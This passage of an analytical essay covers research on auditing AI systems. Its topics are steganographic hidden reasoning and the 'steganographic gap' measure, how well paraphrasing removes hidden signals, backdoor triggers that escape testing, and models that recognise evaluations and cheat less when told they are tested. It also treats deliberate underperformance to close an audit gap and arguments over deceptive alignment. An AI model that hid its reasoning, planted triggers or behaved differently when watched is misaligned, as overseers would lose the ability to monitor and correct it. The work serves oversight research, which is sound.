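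The paraphrases may also have kept some of the payload. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* includes a test of how well paraphrasing removes hidden signals. Usman Anwar, Julianna Piskorz and colleagues trained models to mark an applicant's nationality in summaries of loan applications, using six methods. Two used formatting (such as capital letters in headings), two used wording, and two used content (such as a favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts). A decoder trained on each method read the mark in the original summaries with 100 per cent accuracy.

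After a light paraphrase, the decoders were still right 84 to 100 per cent of the time for five of the six methods. Only the signal in active and passive sentences disappeared. A more aggressive paraphraser disrupted all the formatting and wording signals, but it also damaged the content of 16 per cent of the summaries, compared with 3 per cent for the light one. For example, it changed annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones. Both paraphrasers left the signals in the content almost intact, because preserving the meaning of a text requires preserving those signals.

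These results also bear on a test that Anthropic has used for hidden reasoning in its models. Another model paraphrases a model's written reasoning, and Anthropic trains one copy of an earlier model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the second copy performs as well as the first, this is taken to mean that any hidden code wasn't useful, but Anwar and colleagues point out that the paraphrases could also have preserved the code. If the second copy does worse, the paraphraser may simply have damaged the reasoning.

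### Comparing what two readers can learn

A payload makes a difference between readers, which the complexity of the text doesn't measure. For a payload P and a secret key k, one could instead look at

K(P|M₂) − K(P|M₂,k),

the number of bits that the key saves someone who wants to describe the payload. If Alice uses a one-time pad for a 1,000-bit payload, this is about 1,000 bits, whether or not the stegotext is more complex than the covertext. But if she encrypts a million-bit payload with a 256-bit key, the difference is at most about 256 bits, because a program for P can contain the key. To a monitor who can't find the key, the whole million bits are unreadable. A useful measure must therefore take the reader's abilities into account, as epiplexity does.

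*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced such a measure. Let V be the set of predictors that a reader is able to use, and let H_V(Y|Z) be the lowest average log loss that any of them achieves when predicting Y from Z. (The log loss is log 1/q, where q is the probability that the predictor gave to the correct answer.) The usable information is

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z),

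the improvement that Z makes possible. If V contains every possible predictor, this equals Shannon's mutual information.

When V is limited, some familiar rules fail. Processing Z can increase its usable information, which is why decrypting a file helps a reader even though, by Levin's non-growth law, it creates no algorithmic information. Usable information is also asymmetric, so the amount Z provides about Y can differ from the amount Y provides about Z. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of a reader restricted to linear predictors, who may get little from a representation that encodes Y in a highly non-linear form, even if it contains a lot of information. The entropy of a pair also may not equal the entropy of one member plus the entropy of the other given the first, so results that rely on that equation no longer apply.

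Anwar and colleagues replace log loss with any measure of success at a task, such as the share of correct answers. Let U_V(Y|X) be the best average success of a reader who sees only the question X, and U_V(Y|X,Z) the best success when the reader also sees the text Z. The difference is the usable information in Z for that reader and that task:

I_V = U_V(Y|X,Z) − U_V(Y|X).

They then compare two readers. The Receiver may know the code, and the Sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't. The steganographic gap is

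Δ = I_rec − I_sen,

and dividing it by I_rec gives the normalised gap, the fraction of the text's usefulness that only the Receiver can exploit. In one of their experiments, a text raised the Receiver's accuracy by 51.2 percentage points and the Sentinel's by 3.5. The gap was 47.7 points and the normalised gap 0.93.

To use this method, an auditor must be able to intercept the text, show it to both readers and score their answers without letting them do any harm. The method suits the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, where the same model writes Z as Alice and later uses it as Bob. The auditor can give Z to another copy of that model as the Receiver and to a trusted model as the Sentinel.

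### The steganographic gap in practice

Current models have only limited skill at steganographic reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues had to create most of their hidden messages artificially. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) similarly found that models learn to pass covert messages more easily than they learn to hide their own reasoning in innocent-looking text.

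The simplest experiment used Rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along the alphabet. The Receiver and the Sentinel were the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and both answered school mathematics problems with the help of written reasoning. The Receiver saw the reasoning in plain English, while the Sentinel saw a version in which each word was in cipher with probability p. With p = 0, the reasoning helped both about equally. With p = 0.5, it raised the Receiver's accuracy by 59 percentage points and the Sentinel's by 35, and with p = 0.9 it didn't help the Sentinel at all. This confirms that the measure gives sensible results, but the experiment doesn't test whether a model can use a secret code, because the Receiver never had to decode anything.

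The results depended heavily on the task. Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so the experimenters had first written all the numbers as words. When they left the digits alone, even a full encoding produced almost no gap on the mathematics problems, because the Sentinel could follow the calculations. They had also inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into half of the texts. But when the task was to spot these remarks, the Receiver was right 95 per cent of the time and the Sentinel about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

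In a more realistic experiment, models learned to use code words while tracking a series of coin flips. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another had two code words for each side. With the second model as Receiver and a model that had learned no code words as Sentinel, the normalised gap was 0.92. It fell to 0.29 with the first model as Sentinel, since that model had learned half of the code. When Receiver and Sentinel were copies of the same model, the gap was about zero.

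Letting the Sentinel reason for longer also narrowed the gap, because it often worked out the code. A paraphraser trained to reduce the gap brought it down from 0.93 to 0.06, while an otherwise similar one without that training goal left it at 0.91. With the first paraphraser, the Sentinel's gain from the text rose from 3.5 to 48 percentage points and the Receiver's stayed at 51, so the paraphraser had made the content readable instead of destroying it.

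The measure also detected all six signals in the loan summaries, including those that survived paraphrasing. The Receiver did 27 to 52 percentage points better than the Sentinel. The largest gap arose partly because the Sentinel had never seen summaries in that style. It got only 48 per cent right, but its accuracy rose to 65 per cent when it first rewrote the summaries in its own style.

The most elaborate experiment provides weaker evidence than it appears to. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it put a backdoor into a program. The auditing task was to recover the secret input that triggers the backdoor. With GPT-5 as the Sentinel, the normalised gap rose from 0.32 after 2,000 training examples to 1.00 after 6,000. They interpret this rise as a sign that the Receiver was getting better at hiding its reasoning.

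But GPT-5 often returned an empty answer when it saw the cipher, perhaps because of its safety training, and a Sentinel that declines to try will look like one that can't decode. With GPT-4.1 as Sentinel, the normalised gap was only 0.20 at 6,000 examples. The Receiver's own success rate also fell, from 87 per cent at 5,000 examples to 23.5 per cent at 6,000. The gap in percentage points therefore fell from 56 to 23.5, but the normalised gap doesn't show this because it is divided by the Receiver's own gain. The success rates at 6,000 are all multiples of 1/85, which would fit just 17 test cases run five times.

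### What the gap can miss

The gap appears only on tasks for which the hidden content is useful, and the auditor has to choose the tasks in advance. Anwar and colleagues prove that no finite list of tasks is enough to detect every hidden message. For any such list, the payload can be a random bit that is independent of all the correct answers and encrypted with a one-time pad. The Receiver can read the bit, but it doesn't help with any task on the list, so every gap is zero. On the new task of guessing the bit, the Receiver is always right and the Sentinel is right half the time.

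An auditor still benefits from adding tasks, because a payload escapes detection only if it is useless for all of them. If she worries about overpayments, she can test whether a comment on an invoice helps another copy of the agent predict which invoices the agent will overpay. This test would miss a hidden poem, but the poem wouldn't help anyone overpay.

A second theorem concerns information that is missing during the audit. Let Y be the answer the Receiver wants, and let W be a random bit that appears only when the system is in real use. The sender hides S = Y XOR W, again encrypted with a one-time pad. During the audit, S is a random bit independent of Y, so the gap is zero. W acts as a trigger, because once it appears, the Receiver can combine it with S to recover Y. An auditor who knew that W mattered could detect the payload by including W in her test.

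A positive gap doesn't prove that anyone hid anything, either. Suppose Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Z is Y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A Receiver that guesses 1 whenever Z exceeds ½ is right 69 per cent of the time, while a Sentinel that can only answer 1 is right 50 per cent of the time. The gap is 19 percentage points, even though Z contains no hidden message. Anwar and colleagues recommend using several Sentinels of different ability, since a gap that persists with the most capable one is better evidence of hidden information.

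They also show that the classical theory is a special case, in which the task is to tell whether a text is a stegotext. The normalised gap then equals 1 minus the total variation distance between stegotexts and covertexts (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all texts), so a perfectly secure system has the largest possible gap, 1. This assumes that the Receiver knows which texts carry a payload. In Ryabko and Ryabko's method, however, Bob's decoder also produces random bits from an innocent text. If Alice is sending him a random key, he can't tell a stegotext from an innocent text without another sign, and the gap on this task is zero.

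The most awkward requirement in practice is the cooperation of the model under investigation. The Receiver is usually a copy of that model, and if it recognises the test, it can deliberately do badly and close the gap. Anwar and colleagues argue that a Receiver that ignored its own reasoning altogether would look suspicious, so it would have to do just as badly as the Sentinel. An auditor can make that harder by keeping the Sentinel's identity secret or using several Sentinels. Anwar and colleagues have not tested this defence against a model that is trying to evade it.

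## Inferring a concealed goal from behaviour

A model that fails an auditor's test on purpose behaves, during the test, just like a model that can't do any better. They differ in what they are trying to do, which people normally infer from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't tell an agent's goal from its exact opposite, even if she knows what the agent would do in every possible situation and prefers simple explanations.

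### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what people want by watching them. Most such methods assume that people act optimally apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to infer both a person's goal and how the person falls short of it.

A reward function R assigns a number from −1 to 1 to every combination of state (the situation the agent is in) and action. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely, so watching for longer can't help her.

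Suppose a clerk receives three kinds of invoice. She pays the correct ones, pays the ones with a small overcharge, and rejects duplicates. At least five pairs are compatible with this policy:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for the right decision, −1 for the wrong one | Picks the highest reward, but always pays if the overcharge is small |
| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and follows the list "pay, pay, reject" |
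| 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest reward |
| −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest reward |
| −1 for the right decision, 1 for the wrong one | Picks the lowest reward, but always pays if the overcharge is small |

In the first row, the clerk is honest and a little careless. In the last, she wants to harm the firm but is so bad at it that she succeeds only with small overcharges. A clerk who takes a share of the small overcharges, and rejects duplicates to keep her job, would have much the same reward as the one in the third row, even though that row looks like a trick.

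The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove this, let p ignore its input and always return π. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about an assistant acting without knowing the reward. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done) is at least half the largest regret possible for some reward.

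### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Letting the observer prefer simpler hypotheses does little to solve this problem, though it usually gets around impossibility results of this kind. A planner that ignores its reward looks contrived, but the program needed to describe it is little or no longer than the program for a more natural planner.

The planner p_π always returns π, and the greedy planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward R_π is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. Rows two to four of the table are the pairs (p_π, 0), (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π), which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. They prove that the complexity of each pair is within a constant c of that of the simplest pair compatible with π.

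Take the simplest compatible pair (p, R) and its shortest program. Extend the program so that it applies p to R, which gives π. Then let it build a planner that returns π whatever its input, and attach a reward of zero. The added instructions are the same for every policy, so they have a fixed length, and

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

For (p_g, R_π), the last step instead builds a reward that runs π on the state and checks whether the action matches π's output. For the third pair, it also negates both the planner and the reward.

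The reversed goal needs even less work. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of the reward before applying p, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The two sign changes cancel, so −R explains the behaviour exactly as well as R. Flipping both signs again restores the original pair, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c. The first and last rows of the table are related in this way.

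Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation people would accept for human behaviour is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account of a person has to specify how large this bias is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Those details separate what the person wanted from what was a mistake, a distinction the policy itself does not contain. Observers also disagree about this distinction. American and Indian subjects explained the same acts differently, and some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. The claim that the accepted explanation is more complex is a conjecture with qualitative support. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a formal definition of a "reasonable" explanation would come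 close to solving the whole problem.

### How large the constant is

The theorem is false in a language designed to make the clerk's honest explanation one bit long and every other explanation enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language c-reasonable if the operations in the proof each add at most c bits. They leave it to judgement which values of c are low enough.

In Python, the planner that ignores its reward is `lambda R: pi`, which takes 12 characters, or 96 bits. That is negligible compared with the complexity of a human being, but a simplicity prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes an explanation 96 bits longer 2^96 times less likely. Two explanations whose complexities are "within a constant" of each other can therefore have very different probabilities.

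For people this hardly matters if the conjecture is right, since the reasonable explanation then needs far more than c extra bits. Artificial agents may be different. If programmers wrote a chess program as a search routine plus a score for winning, that pair could well be the shortest description of how the program plays. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, so the true pair would have a higher prior probability. The conjecture is about human irrationality and would need checking before being applied to software.

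This objection is weaker when the goal is reversed. A program that chooses a payment by taking the `max` of `owed - paid` makes the same choices as one that takes the `min` of `paid - owed`. The two expressions have the same length, so any prior based on length gives them the same probability.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue against several proposed fixes. One is to count running time as well as length, as time-bounded complexity does. This does not help because the planner that ignores its reward takes no longer to run than π itself. The greedy planner seems slower because it runs π once for every available action, but a small addition lets it detect a reward of the form R_π, run π once and return the result. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone or the planner alone fails because the degenerate pairs already put nearly all the complexity in one and almost none in the other. Requiring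 the two to be about equally complex excludes the three standard degenerate pairs, but one can divide the states into two groups and use a different degenerate pair on each to split the complexity in any proportion.

Yet people infer what others want all the time, and they often agree on what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, and call these normative assumptions. The most obvious one is that an agent is usually fairly good at getting what it wants.

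### Goals that explain competence

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has proposed a definition of goal-directedness that contains such an assumption. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) gives the idea. For each utility function u (which plays the part of the reward), find the least complex policy that does at least as well as π by the standard of u, and subtract the complexity of u. The goal that best describes π is the one with the largest difference. On a fixed machine this amounts to

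g(π) = max over u of [ min { K(π′) : π′ does at least as well as π on u } − K(u) ].

So a policy is goal-directed if a short goal explains why it has to be complicated.

None of the degenerate explanations scores well on this measure. If u is zero everywhere, every policy qualifies, including a one-line program, so the difference is negligible. If u is R_π, only π qualifies, but R_π is about as complex as π, so the difference is close to zero. The reversed goal fails because a strong chess player does badly at losing, so a very short program that resigns at once does at least as well.

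The definition has a flaw if K puts no limit on running time. Given u and a description of the environment, a short program can search through all policies and pick the best. The minimum is then at most K(u) plus the complexity of the environment, up to a constant, so g(π) can't exceed the complexity of the environment by more than a constant. Chess has short rules, so against a simple opponent even a world-class program would score very low. The definition is useful only with a time limit, such as one second per move. Suppose winning takes 5,000 bits to define, and no policy shorter than ten million bits plays as well within that limit. The difference is then nearly ten million bits.

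*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, that does not use program lengths. It depends on how well one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that the agent pursues a given utility function. A policy that minimizes utility can score as high as one that maximizes it, so a high score on this measure also leaves open whether the agent pursues the goal or its reverse.

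### The cost of a 128-bit trigger

The clerk's habit shows in every batch of invoices. A concealed goal is harder to infer because it shapes the policy without showing in the behaviour observed so far.

Let h be an honest invoice program, and τ a random 128-bit number. A second program π pursues a different goal, R₂, whenever τ appears in the reference field, and behaves like h otherwise. To describe π one needs h, the trigger, the second goal and a few instructions to join them:

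K(π) ≤ K(h) + 128 + K(R₂) + a small overhead.

The agent can pursue the second goal, R₂, with the skills it already has, so R₂ needs no separate planner. If R₂ is "pay the full amount requested", adding it might take a few hundred bits.

For a random trigger, the number of bits needed can't be much lower, because h and π together determine τ. An easily described trigger, such as a row of zeros or a particular date, needs fewer bits, but a tester may think of it too.

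Suppose the auditor runs 2^40 tests, about 1.1 trillion, and chooses them independently of τ. Each reference number has a probability of 2^(−128) of being the trigger, so the chance that any of them hits it is at most

2^40 · 2^(−128) = 2^(−88),

or about one in 3 × 10^26. She may choose each test in the light of earlier results, because until she hits the trigger, those results show her only which numbers are not τ. For an even chance of success she would need 2^127 different reference numbers, and at a billion billion a second that takes about five trillion years.

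A clean record is therefore almost no evidence against a trigger of this kind, because a program with one was almost certain to pass the tests too. If she thought before the tests that the program had a 1 per cent chance of having a trigger, she should still put the chance at about 1 per cent afterwards.

If future invoices come from the same distribution as the test invoices, these 2^40 tests without a failure do show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the program overpays on fewer than about three invoices in a trillion. Nobody is likely to set off a random trigger by accident, so the remaining danger is that someone who knows τ will send it.

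Kosoy's measure doesn't distinguish a concealed goal in π from a strange defect. If we interpret π as having a concealed goal, that goal includes the trigger and R₂, which makes it about 128 + K(R₂) bits longer than the honest goal. But every policy that does as well by the concealed goal must also include the trigger and R₂, so the difference between the policy's complexity and the goal's stays about the same as for an honest goal with a fault in the program.

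### Reading the agent as well as watching it

The code of π contains the information about τ that no analysis of a clean log can supply, by Levin's non-growth law. With unlimited time, an auditor could extract this information by running π on every input, provided that π always halts and she can recognise an improper payment.

With feasible time, her chance of finding a trigger depends heavily on how the program is written. A trigger in plain view is easy to find by reading the code, but if one-way functions exist, a program can check for the trigger in a way that reveals that some input is special without letting her work out which one. An unexplained special case is reason enough to reject an invoice program, even if she doesn't know τ. A large neural network is harder to judge because nobody wrote its rules as separate lines and much of what it does is still unexplained. She can look for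 internal signals that accompany a behaviour, or change part of the network and see what happens, but failing to find a trigger in these ways does not prove that there is none.

An agent's internals can also help show what it wants when its behaviour leaves that open. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house of kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely. He has been betting as if he had them. Alice calls. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win big and expect to lose. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation.

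Armstrong and Mindermann then give two algorithms that Alice might be following. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Someone who saw the code could tell which algorithm Alice would follow if she wanted money, but only if a variable with a name like "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. A programmer chose those names, and brains and trained networks don't come with such labels. An auditor who infers a goal from an agent's internals therefore has to assume something about what the internal signals mean, though that assumption may be much easier to test than one made from behaviour alone.

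### When the agent can recognise a test

The figure of 2^(−88) depends on the auditor choosing her tests independently of the trigger. That assumption is reasonable if the trigger is a random number, but plainly wrong if the trigger is "this is not a test". An agent with that trigger would behave well in every test it recognised, and a trillion more tests of the same kind would add no evidence. The condition may also have a short description, since it contains no random number and a capable model may already have learned to tell a test from real use.

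Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reported on 2 December 2026 that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), notes that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from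 almost no test recognition to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without being able to recognise one. If it had the same suspicion in 96 per cent of its real work, it would have no useful way of telling tests from real work. A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so the auditor also needs to know how much the behaviour depends on the recognition.

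The evidence on that is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in OpenAI's production use. In each long task, an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real situations, which is the opposite of what one would expect from an agent concealing a goal. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective of the evaluation changed its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect objective changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

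*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a newer model that suggests the opposite. The experiment used a task that tempts models to cheat, and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53. The author calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and used a single environment. For that model and task, the behaviour an auditor sees depends on whether the model thinks someone is measuring it.

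Anthropic has also looked for test recognition inside its models. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, internal readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) quotes these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices, or even in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts as a separate risk, and lists as a limitation that test recognition may be more common than the company believes.

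An agent that relies on recognising tests is in one respect easier to catch than one with a random trigger, because it can mistake a test for real use. Suppose it makes this mistake in one test in a hundred, independently each time, and then misbehaves in a way the auditor can see. The chance that it gets through 1,000 tests without misbehaving is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. The same 1,000 tests would be useless against the random trigger. A more cautious agent could behave well whenever it had any doubt, but it would then miss most of its real opportunities to misbehave.

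The auditor can also try to make her tests unrecognisable. This is steganography with the roles exchanged, since she now hides something and the agent is the warden. If her tests have exactly the same distribution as real inputs, no agent can do better than guess which is which, and the bound of three failures in a trillion applies again. Replaying recorded invoices comes close to matching the distribution, but this is much harder for rare and dangerous situations because there are few real cases to copy.

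### Deception and confusion

An agent that does the wrong thing may be hiding its goal, or it may have misunderstood what people wanted. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, tries to distinguish the two using Shannon's mutual information. Young imagines two robot gardeners whose owners want native plants in a natural arrangement. Alpha has learned a different idea of beauty, and shows its owner imported tulips planted in perfect hexagons. Beta knows what its owner likes but wants to save effort, so it plants native flowers for her visits and replaces them with grass after she leaves.

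Let G be the goal that a person intends (Young's own symbol is H, which also stands for entropy), A the agent's actual goal and B its behaviour. Let O be 1 when someone is evaluating the agent and 0 otherwise. An agent is confused, or has undergone "goal drift", if

I(G;A) ≪ H(G), while I(A;B|O=1) ≈ I(A;B|O=0) ≈ H(A).

Its goal carries little information about the intended one, but it acts on that goal whether or not anyone is watching. An agent is deceptive if

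I(A;B|O=1) ≪ I(A;B|O=0).

Under observation, its behaviour also carries more information about G than about A, and when nobody is watching it is the other way round.

For a numerical example, suppose a firm runs many invoice agents and tosses a coin to decide whether to tell each one to pay suppliers early or late. G then has one bit of entropy. Aligned agents do as they are told. Confused agents garble the instruction so badly that their goal is a fresh coin toss, which they follow openly. Deceptive agents also have a goal that is a fresh coin toss, but they follow the instruction whenever the firm is checking. If the firm checks half of all payments, the quantities in bits are:

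| | Aligned | Confused | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(G;A) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I(A;B\|O=1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I(A;B\|O=0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| I(G;B\|O=1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| I(B;O\|A) | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

The last row measures how much an agent's behaviour depends on observation once its goal is known. Young suggests using it to tell deception from confusion. Confusion can also be partial. For example, an agent that misreads its instruction 11 per cent of the time has an I(G;A) of about half a bit.

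Young stresses that confused and deceptive agents can look the same to an observer. In this example, both kinds pay early half the time, so they look the same only if the observer ignores the instructions. An auditor who knows what the firm asked for will see the confused agents get it wrong in half of the checks and the deceptive ones never. She can't distinguish the deceptive agents from the aligned ones by checking, and the two have the same entry for I(G;B|O=1).

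Reversed goals are also a problem for the definitions, because mutual information measures whether two things vary together, not whether they agree. Suppose an agent always pays late when told to pay early, and early when told to pay late. Its goal determines the intended one exactly, so I(G;A) is a full bit and the agent is perfectly aligned by Young's criteria.

The invoice program with the 128-bit trigger doesn't count as deceptive either, unless someone sends the trigger. In ordinary use it behaves as it does in tests, so the two conditional quantities are practically equal. Because mutual information is defined for a distribution, H(A) and every term containing A are zero for a single agent with one fixed goal. The definitions apply to a population of agents whose goals vary, and an auditor often has only one. Algorithmic mutual information would apply to a single agent, but its logarithmic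 error could easily be larger than the description of a simple goal.

Young writes that goals are "not directly accessible" and that estimating these quantities for a language model is a long-term aim, "if possible at all". Reducing a model's text to a count, such as keyword frequency, may lose the subtleties that matter. The framework also treats a goal as a single, fixed variable, whereas real goals have parts and priorities and may change over time. The same behaviour often has two possible explanations. A chatbot that endorses a user's mistake may have learned to put agreement above accuracy, or it may detect the mistake but point it out only when its answers are not being scored.

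Young proposes a first experiment with a simple learning agent that collects items on a grid. In episodes marked as evaluation, the agent is rewarded for ordinary items and gets either nothing or a penalty for secret ones. In unmarked episodes, the secret items are worth far more. An agent that learned this well would collect ordinary items under evaluation and secret ones otherwise. The experimenter would infer the agent's goal from what it prefers in unmarked episodes and estimate the mutual information by counting.

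In this experiment the inferred goal is "collect secret items", which makes the agent appear deceptive. But the same policy also fits an agent that wants ordinary items in marked episodes and secret items in unmarked ones, which is exactly what the experimenters rewarded, and that pursues this goal openly in both. The first reading assumes that an agent shows its real goal when nobody is watching. That is sensible for people, but it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the counts can't confirm it.

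## Do simplicity priors favour deceptive agents?

An agent that behaves well only to get through training can leave the same record as an honest one, but an auditor can still ask which kind of agent training was more likely to produce. Some AI safety researchers argue that training favours short programs and that a deceptive agent can be a shorter program than an honest one, because it can have a very simple goal and work out everything else. The argument uses the mathematics of the Solomonoff prior. However, the deceptive agent's advantage may be only about fifty bits, and changing the programming language can alter the difference in length by more than that.

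### The Solomonoff prior

A simplicity prior gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter programs. To define Solomonoff's version, feed a universal machine U with coin tosses as its program. The prior probability of a string x is the probability that U's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs p that make U print x, with or without more output after it. (Each p ends at the last bit U reads before it finishes printing x.)

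*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the same prior, M, as a mixture of every probability distribution ν that a program can compute, each weighted by 2^(−k), where k is the length of its program. So M(x) is at least 2^(−k) · ν(x), up to a constant factor. If a 1,000-bit program describes the source of a log, encoding the log with M takes only about 1,000 bits more than encoding it with the true probabilities, however long the log is. However, no program can compute M.

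Evidence doesn't change the relative weight of two programs that have made the same predictions so far. If one is 20 bits longer, it stays about a million times less probable. So if an honest and a deceptive agent behave identically in training, their relative probability depends only on the lengths of their programs.

The prior makes the invoice program with the 128-bit trigger at least 2^128 times less probable than the honest one, up to a constant factor. For a deceptive agent to be more probable than an honest one, it has to leave out something that the honest agent needs.

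### The case for a shorter deceiver

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) calls an agent deceptively aligned if it looks aligned in training because it is trying to look aligned for some further purpose. He compares three kinds of agent that all behave perfectly in training. The first has the developers' objective written into it. The second has a pointer to that objective, such as "whatever the head of the company wants". The third, the deceptive agent, has a different long-term goal, such as getting gold coins, and does what training rewards so that it can pursue that goal later.

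His argument that the deceptive agent is the shortest has four premises:

1. Training finds the simplest program that does well on the training data, whatever route it takes to get there.
2. A successful agent consists of a model of the world, a search procedure and an objective. The tasks are so hard that every successful agent needs essentially the same world model and search procedure.
3. An agent with a long-term goal can work out what training rewards while it runs, so its program doesn't have to store this.
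4. Some long-term goals are much shorter to describe than the training objective.

Suppose the training objective takes 10,000 bits to write down and the goal "gold coins, for ever" takes 100. The deceptive program is then 9,900 bits shorter than one that stores the objective, and the gap grows as developers ask for more complicated behaviour.

Hubinger is only slightly inclined to believe the first premise. It is supported by the fact that networks learning arithmetic sometimes perform poorly for a long time and then settle on the exact rule. But copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes performed completely differently on related tasks, which suggests that the route training takes matters. He expects deception even if the route does matter, because turning an agent's existing goals into long-term ones is a small change that would quickly improve its performance.

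He doesn't claim to know how large the advantage is, and describes developers as "some number of bits underwater". If the number is 10, an easy remedy such as combining several models might be enough, but if it is 10,000, they may have to redesign training altogether.

### The objective is already in the world model

Carlsmith examines this argument in detail in *Scheming AIs* (2023) and points out that the deceptive agent must also understand the training objective, or it couldn't pretend to pursue it. Both agents have the same world model, so the relevant quantity is the conditional complexity K(objective | world model), which may be tiny.

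We can replace the long-term goal of any deceptive agent of the kind Hubinger describes with "do what training rewards". The program already contains whatever it needs to work out what training rewards, so the new instruction only has to refer to that. The reference doesn't get longer as the objective gets more complicated. This reduces the deceiver's advantage from 9,900 bits to the difference in length between two short references.

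"What training rewards" may not be what the developers intended. If their checks have a loophole, an agent with this instruction will use it. Hubinger makes a related point with ducklings, which follow the first thing they see after hatching. This rule is a short pointer to "mother", but it fails when the first thing they see is a human, and a better pointer takes more bits. However, he also assumes that training covers every such case. A deceptive agent would then have to work out the right answer in all of them, and an agent that does what training rewards can use the same reasoning.

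Carlsmith estimates the remaining difference with a toy model. Suppose the world model contains 2^50 concepts (about a million billion) that could serve as goals, so each can have its own 50-bit address. If the honest goal has an address of roughly average length, pointing to it takes at most 50 bits more than pointing to the simplest goal that would motivate deception. At one parameter per bit, those 50 bits would take up one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith concludes that deceptive agents can probably have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small.

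Freeing 50 parameters for other uses would hardly improve a network's performance, but under the Solomonoff prior, a 50-bit advantage means odds of 2^50 to one. Carlsmith's estimate therefore answers the argument only if training favours brevity much less strongly than that prior does.

The prior doesn't give a stable answer for differences this small. Changing the programming language can shift a complexity by hundreds or thousands of bits, which could easily reverse an advantage of 50 bits. Carlsmith suspects that many discussions treat simplicity as an objective property that different languages measure imperfectly, and he doesn't want to assume this.

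Carlsmith also doubts the argument because a deceptive agent has to reason about when to stop pretending, which may take extra parameters. And if training selected hard for simple goals, it should produce agents with the simplest long-term goal of all, such as maximising hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. He is sceptical that it would. One could reply that goals which featured in training are easier to encode, but that would apply to the developers' objective too.

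Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken the motive for deception. A deceptive agent plays along with training partly to keep its goal from being changed. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones anyway, playing along doesn't protect the agent's goal.

### Charging for running time

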